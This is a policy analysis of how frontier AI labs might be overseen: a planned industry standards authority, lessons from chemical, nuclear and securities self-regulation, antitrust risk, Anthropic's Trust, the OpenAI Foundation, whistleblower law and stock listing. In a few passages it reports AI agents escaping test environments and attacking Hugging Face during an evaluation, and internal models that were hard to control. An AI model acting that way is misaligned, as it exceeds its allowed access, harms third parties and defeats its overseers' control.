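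On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* revealed that the three companies were going ahead without the government. They hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of the year or early in 2027, but there was no public sign of a launch by early December. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by the Chinese financial journalist 李, gives the fullest account of the authority's planned work. The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors and work out how labs should carry out their existing voluntary promises. The planners had not decided whether it should test models itself or leave that to CAISI, which some of them thought lacked the resources.

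They were also considering people to run it, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, was a possible scientific adviser. METR already assesses Anthropic and OpenAI, so Barnes would have to stay out of decisions about certifying auditors. The working group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

No enforcement powers have been made public. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who warns that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, including a duty to fix what the testers find. Members could create such a duty by contract. For example, each could deposit $1 billion and forfeit it for launching a model that had failed the tests. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and a lab that expected to gain more than $1 billion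 could forfeit the deposit and launch anyway.

Five days after The Information's report, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord, whose six signatories promised to discuss common standards. The industry therefore has two sets of talks about standards. Meta and Nvidia take part in the talks under the accord, but they opposed government plans for the other set.

### Chemicals, reactors and air pollution

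In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the American chemical makers' trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to accept its codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. But in the programme's first decade, the association did not have outsiders check compliance and expelled nobody for breaking the codes.

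*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) tracked the toxic emissions of about 3,600 American chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, comparing each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members of Responsible Care started out dirtier than comparable companies and improved more slowly than non-members. Because companies chose whether to join, the study does not prove that membership made them worse, but it provides no evidence that membership made them cleaner. King and Lenox concluded that an industry body has trouble controlling its members without explicit sanctions.

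In two studies published in 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme, raised members' toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants, but cut their accidents by about two-thirds. One explanation is that an accident destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours. If so, a voluntary AI body might help labs protect their model weights from theft but do little to stop them from releasing a profitable model that endangers other people.

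The American nuclear industry did better after the Three Mile Island accident, when utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as an inspection body. INPO, which Joseph Rees studied in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), sends teams that include experienced staff from other utilities to inspect and grade each plant. It keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives when they meet, so a chief executive with a bad plant has to face colleagues who fear that an accident there would close their plants too. Emergency shutdowns fell from more than seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. Government regulation also became stricter over that period, so we can't credit INPO with the whole drop.

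Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the federal regulator learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent the utility's board a scathing assessment of its management, and the chairman and president soon left. Rees argued that INPO's influence depended on the federal regulator standing behind it. INPO supplied expertise that the regulator lacked, but the regulator could order a shutdown, which the utility could not ignore.

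Another reason to be cautious about copying INPO is that the utilities Rees studied mostly had local monopolies, so one could tell another how to run a reactor more safely without losing customers to it. AI labs compete for the same customers, and sharing a safety technique may also reveal how to build a better model. The labs also fear a common disaster, but they have much more reason to withhold information from each other.

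In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) examined what helps companies keep such promises. They studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had promised the Environmental Protection Agency that they would look for and report their own violations. Facilities that made this promise were more likely to follow through if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had poor compliance records or had promised under an explicit threat of punishment. These are correlations among companies that volunteered, but they suggest that government inspection makes self-regulation work better rather than replacing it.

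The most important difference between these industries was the consequences for a company that ignored its peers. A chemical company in Responsible Care faced almost none, while a nuclear operator faced inspectors, embarrassment, higher insurance premiums and possibly a closed plant. The Frontier Model Forum resembles the early Responsible Care, and the planned authority would be more like INPO if its testing rules were demanding. But it would still lack the backing of a federal regulator that could shut down a dangerous system.

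### Capture when there are only a dozen members

Members of an SRO can use it to protect their profits. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in 70 of 100 leading stocks on the Nasdaq exchange almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. By sticking to quarters, they kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide and earned more on each trade. In 1996 the SEC censured the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, for failing to police these dealers. As Thomas notes, the SEC then required the association to have a more diverse board with seats for the public.

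Thomas replies that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that an SRO would at least bring them into a formal process with public comment. That is a fair point about who gets heard, but an official body's approval carries more weight than a lobbyist's opinion, so a lenient SRO could give a dangerous model a certificate that a court or customer would trust.

The small number of labs makes capture harder to prevent. FINRA's budget is roughly $430,000 per member, so it could lose almost any one of them without financial trouble. An AI SRO with 12 members and a budget of $240 million would need an average of $20 million per member, and the largest labs would probably pay far more. A lab that contributed a quarter of the budget could frighten the staff by threatening to withhold its share. Congress could prevent this by setting the fees in law and collecting them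 as a tax.

If each of 12 member labs had a board seat, as Thomas proposes, the majority of independents that Hassabis wants would require at least 13 more directors, and a board of 25 might be too slow for a field that changes every month. It might be better to give the labs three or four seats in total and let them choose who fills them. Their experts would still sit on the technical committees, where their knowledge is most useful.

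Thomas also sees an advantage in having few labs to supervise. Bernard Madoff hid his fraud among thousands of brokers, but a supervisor with only a dozen labs could know each one well. INPO's history supports this. Its pressure worked partly because the chief executives all knew one another. But people who know each other well may also be reluctant to punish one another, so Thomas wants strong whistleblower protections and an agency willing to overrule the SRO.

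### Small developers and open weights

Three days before OpenAI confirmed the talks, the leaders of the dominant labs publicly agreed to slow down. The next day Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to the largest companies writing them.

A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If testing costs $10 million a year, it takes 0.2% of revenue at a company that earns $5 billion and 20% at one that earns $50 million. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, and King notes that the FRONTIER Act places no duties on most AI companies. Thomas adds that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing power, so the cost of compliance would not keep many competitors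 out.

These replies address the cost of the rules better than their content. A lab that sells access to its model can pass a safety test by adding filters around the model, but a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot. If a rule required every model to stay safe after a determined user altered it, hardly any developer could publish a capable model. That might be the right policy for models that can design weapons, but labs that sell access would profit from it even if it were the wrong one.

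Makers of steel pipe once used a safety standard in this way. In 1980 an American fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring, which competed with steel. Steel interests signed up 230 new members to vote against the proposal at the meeting, and it lost by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic pipe sued under antitrust law and won $3.8 million in damages, which the law tripled. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1988, partly because the steel interests had an economic stake in the result and no official authority.

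According to 李, the planned Standards Authority's first evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many open-model developers, who might come under the rules later if their models became capable enough. They could then have to follow standards they had no part in writing. Hassabis would reserve board seats for representatives of open-source developers. The Authority should also publish the evidence for any rule that treats open models differently, so that a developer who suspects protectionism can challenge it.

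### Developers abroad

An American rule does not bind a company in China or France that sells elsewhere. Hassabis would apply the tests to any frontier model deployed in the United States, wherever its developer is based and whether or not the developer publishes the weights. Foreign labs would have to pass to reach American customers, and the size of the market gives them a reason to. But officials could do little to stop Americans from downloading weights from foreign websites. Hassabis told Axios that open models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months.

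A rule can reduce a lab's losses to competitors even if it doesn't cover every company. In the example at the start of this section, a lab lost $150 million to rivals because it launched late. If unregulated rivals could take only a fifth of that business, the lab would lose $30 million to them, and the total cost of the delay would fall from $200 million to $80 million. Partial coverage is less reassuring for safety, because a single careless developer outside the rules could still cause the disaster the rules are meant to prevent.

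According to Rubio-Licht, Elon Musk proposed in September that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" let rivals test their models before release. Rivals have the necessary skill and a strong incentive to find faults. They also have an incentive to exaggerate what they find and to learn how the other model works, so a neutral body would have to run the tests or at least repeat them.

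*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, in a statement the Dutch government published on 22 September. Such a body would take years to build, but countries could accept each other's test results in the meantime. Developers would then not have to repeat the same tests, and they would have less reason to move to a country with weak rules.

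### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree to sell less or improve their products more slowly normally break the law. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would leave subscribers with less for their money.

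*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that most of the alleged coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his call for a slowdown and Sam Altman, Musk and Hassabis each publicly agreed. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

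The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. American courts have long held that similar behaviour alone is not enough, and four executives can praise the same idea on the same day without promising each other anything. But if the plaintiffs do prove an agreement, the companies may not be able to defend it on safety grounds. In 1978 engineers argued before the Supreme Court that their ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe. The Court refused to weigh safety against competition and left that choice to Congress.

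The labs' antitrust risk depends on what they agree to do. Warning each other about a jailbreak does not reduce what customers can buy, and in 2014 the federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to be a problem. A shared test is riskier because it could exclude a competitor. A joint slowdown, which Hassabis's body could coordinate, is the riskiest because the companies would be agreeing to hold back their products.

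Amodei had foreseen this difficulty. He wrote in his essay that it would help if the government mediated or at least enabled the labs' discussions, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman replied that safety work does not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of those who answered its question on the issue opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance is quicker than an exemption and leaves the law in force if companies misuse their meetings. But it would not bind private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers, so cautious lawyers might still tell a lab to avoid any talks about slowing down.

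An SRO created by Congress would have firmer antitrust protection. Thomas notes that FINRA can coordinate rival firms' standards without antitrust liability because a statute established the system. But in 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had ordered its members to cut their telephone links with a Texas broker without giving the broker reasons or a hearing. The Court found that the exchange could not claim immunity for an act that no public authority could review. The planned Standards Authority would be in a weaker position than the exchange because it would have neither a statute nor a supervisor. If it refused to certify a rival's auditor or declared an open model unsafe, it should expect to defend the decision in court.

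## Boards, employees and shareholders as a check

Courts, auditors and regulators usually learn about a danger at a lab only after someone inside has noticed it. On 27 June 2026 OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), a critical review by legal and advocacy groups. The agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Outsiders could not overrule the advice because OpenAI did not disclose the problem until 21 July.

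People inside a lab can act sooner than outsiders. Directors can refuse a launch or dismiss the chief executive, employees can report a problem or resign, and shareholders can sue. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must weigh a public purpose and the people their company affects alongside profit. This lets a board put safety ahead of revenue without much fear of a lawsuit, but does not require it to. Only shareholders, not people harmed by the company's models, can sue over how directors balance these interests. In a listed company, shareholders need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to bring such a suit.

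### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Trust is a small group of people with no financial interest in the company. In October 2026 its members were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat vacant. They choose their own successors. The Trust holds a special class of shares that pays nothing but generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions. If they thought a launch was reckless, their main remedy would be to appoint directors who would stop it.

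That remedy is uncertain because the Trust might not control a majority of the board. The Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders, who hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, can elect the other three. But for one of the Trust's four seats, the board's nominating committee can reject the Trust's choice of director, or a removal without alleged misconduct, and put the decision to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. In a serious dispute, the Trust and the founders could therefore each be sure of only three seats, and employees might decide the seventh. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

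Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to do that job, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over its board (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report). The Trust, which is meant to restrain management, has thus made it easier for a manager to help choose directors.

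A vacancy can also cost the Trust its majority. Before the listing, the Trust had filled only three of its four seats, so its appointees made up half of the six directors, and the company's charter let the chief executive break a tie (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The trustees could have fixed this by filling the fourth seat.

The trustees' independence and expertise are harder to judge. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left the Trust in August to become an Anthropic executive (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason to avoid conflict with it, though Cuéllar's move does not show that he was lenient as a trustee. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Its members have run large institutions, but they would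 need advice on whether a particular model was dangerous. Anthropic's policy lets them request outside reviews, which should help.

Outsiders have also had trouble learning the Trust's full powers. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the Trust could block major decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. In 2023 Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

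### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has stronger formal powers. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made it accept conditions. The Foundation alone appoints the commercial company's directors. It would keep that power even if it sold its 26% stake, because the power comes from a separate class of share (Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*). On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

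The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more information, and that nobody had resisted. His testimony is the clearest evidence that an internal body can slow a frontier lab, but he did not say which models the committee delayed or for how long, so the delays may have done OpenAI very little harm.

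Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), another critical review. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September. Bret Taylor chairs both boards and runs a company that partners with OpenAI. A director who approved a launch as a member of one board would then have to judge it impartially as a member of the other.

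The Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026)). If delaying a launch for a long time cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose almost $17 billion that it could have spent on medical research or other charity. Its directors could therefore sincerely believe that launching served the mission.

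| Question | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Which directors does it choose? | Four of seven, one subject to a possible employee vote | All of the company's directors |
| How could it stop a release? | Through the directors it elects | Through its safety committee |
| Does it profit if the company grows? | No | Yes |
| Do its members also run the company? | No | Nine of 11 sit on the company's board |
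| Can a public official enforce its role? | No special agreement | Yes, under the 2025 conditions |

### What a safety committee can stop

Under Delaware law, a board committee has the powers the board gives it. One committee may be limited to reading reports, while another may have the power to decide whether tests were adequate, demand stronger safeguards or forbid a launch. The board committees promised under the White House accord would be closer to the first kind, since their stated job is to review compliance. Anthropic has a safety and risk committee of two directors, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen consider requiring AI start-ups to have a board committee on safety and security.

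If the model needed the committee's approval, the lab that planned to launch on Friday with inadequate safeguards could not go ahead unless the members agreed. If the committee had only a veto, the members would have to learn about the red team's finding on Tuesday, understand it and meet by Thursday, and executives could prevent a veto by sending the report late. The safest arrangement would require the committee's approval, let the head of the red team contact its members directly, and stop the chief executive from removing members.

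Part-time directors also need staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's committee had anyone dedicated to helping it oversee the company, and could not establish whether its members had heard about earlier escapes from OpenAI's test environments. Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring and had only public information, so the committee may have had more help than was publicly known. But a few directors with other jobs cannot follow thousands of agents without staff. The Hugging Face attack also came during testing, long before anyone would have asked the directors to approve a release.

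### What the law protects when employees speak up

Most American employers can dismiss staff at will, so an engineer who refuses to work on a launch could be fired. California law, however, protects employees who refuse to help break a statute. Because SB 53 makes it unlawful for a lab to breach its published framework, the lab may not punish someone for refusing to help launch a model in breach of that framework. This gives safety staff more leverage than a voluntary policy does.

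SB 53 also protects some employees who report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell directors about the reports every quarter. An employee who sues successfully over retaliation can recover legal fees.

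The main gap in these protections is that they cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who learned that a customer had received a model without its safeguards would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not of dangerous conduct that is legal. SB 53 does not cover contractors, so an embedded assessor from METR depends on the access agreement for protection. It also does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist, even if officials have ignored a report. And because SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, an employee worried about a smaller disaster may not be protected.

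Federal law helps whistleblowers mainly when a safety problem is also a fraud on investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report such fraud, so Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company went public. The SEC can also pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a case with penalties above $1 million. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect reports about AI dangers directly and would cover contractors. European law is already broader, though it will help employees in Europe more than those in the United States. Since August 2026, its whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act, and they cover contractors, former staff and, in limited cases, disclosures to the public.

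### Leaving or staying

Several employees made their objections public in 2026 by resigning. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic as head of alignment science, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* by Digital Market Reports.

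On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged others to follow in an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. There is a good argument for leaving, because a lab will struggle to replace each person who goes, and a respected safety team can make a reckless company look responsible. People who leave can also speak more freely, though not always. In 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after the report.

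The argument for staying is that someone has to find the faults. An outside critic could not have read the logs on 27 June, and if a lab's most cautious people leave, less cautious ones will interpret the next ambiguous test. Staff who stay can also use a written rule in everyday arguments, as Karnofsky described at Anthropic. They have more influence if they can name in advance what would make them resign, because a threat to leave puts pressure on the lab for longer than a single departure does. But an employee with valuable shares and interesting work may keep finding reasons to think those conditions have not quite been met.

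On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to control in tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Six days later Anthropic announced its pause on releasing new advanced models. The timing is consistent with staff influence, but executives had seen the same test results and may have reached the same conclusion themselves.

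Staff pressure can also work against a board. After a staff revolt restored Sam Altman at OpenAI in 2023, most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). At Anthropic, employees may decide a disputed board seat, which gives them a formal vote in a similar conflict. They might use it to protect a cautious trustee or the value of their shares.

### What a stock market listing changes

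Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each, according to the Associated Press. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can recover losses caused by an important falsehood or omission in the company's registration statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. If the discovery of a hidden safety problem lowered the share price by $10, and every buyer in the offering could claim, Anthropic would owe $9.8 billion, whereas the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

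Securities law gives a company a strong reason to be candid, and Anthropic disclosed in its filings that it had met its threshold for AI research. But the law protects investors, not other people the company's models might harm. A company can comply by warning investors that its models may be dangerous, and still release them. Mowshowitz thinks even the warnings were mild, and that Anthropic's filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

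Shareholders can also sue directors who pay no attention to safety. After the two 737 MAX crashes, investors argued in a Delaware court that Boeing's board had failed to monitor the safety of its aircraft. In 2021 the judge let the case proceed, noting that no board committee had been responsible for safety. The directors' insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle. A case like this encourages other boards to set up safety committees and keep minutes. Such a suit is much less likely to succeed against directors who received a warning, discussed it and made a bad decision.

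The share price creates pressure in the opposite direction. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz called poor growth by the company's standards. It made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter and has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That commitment equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion. To meet these costs, Anthropic needs to keep selling better models, regardless of what its charter allows.

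Public shareholders cannot vote out Anthropic's founders, so they cannot directly order the company to move faster, but they can sell their shares. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the value of employees' shares, which puts pressure on a lab that depends on both. The founders' control therefore protects a decision to slow down only if they are willing to accept a lower share price and its effects. It also protects a decision to speed up, because shareholders who want more caution cannot outvote them either.

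The day before the listing, critics published a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited its decision in February to drop the unilateral pause, and counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The Next Web listed Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark among the signers, who ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. Anthropic still argues that limits should bind every developer, because pausing alone would favour careless rivals. Both sides can be right, since a company may be more careful than its rivals and still not be safe. The shares rose 17% on their first day, so the statement did not visibly worry investors.

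### Where insiders still need outsiders

Internal checks work best as a source of early information and short delays. A safety committee can hold back a model for a week while staff repeat a test, which no outside body could arrange as quickly. But the committee cannot make competitors wait, so its own company loses more the longer the delay lasts. Directors who would accept a week's delay may refuse six months, and most of the people who can overrule them own shares, so they would also lose from a long delay.

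A law could connect the two kinds of oversight with little added burden. A lab would have to tell a regulator within a day whenever executives or directors overruled a recommendation from the safety committee or the head of safety to delay a model. The regulator would then learn of these disputes without having to watch everything, and without an employee having to risk a career to raise the alarm. This rule would have caught the dispute in the Friday launch example, but it would not have helped on 27 June, when the responders themselves saw no need to stop the test. When everyone inside a lab makes the same mistake, an outsider who can see the same logs is needed to catch it.
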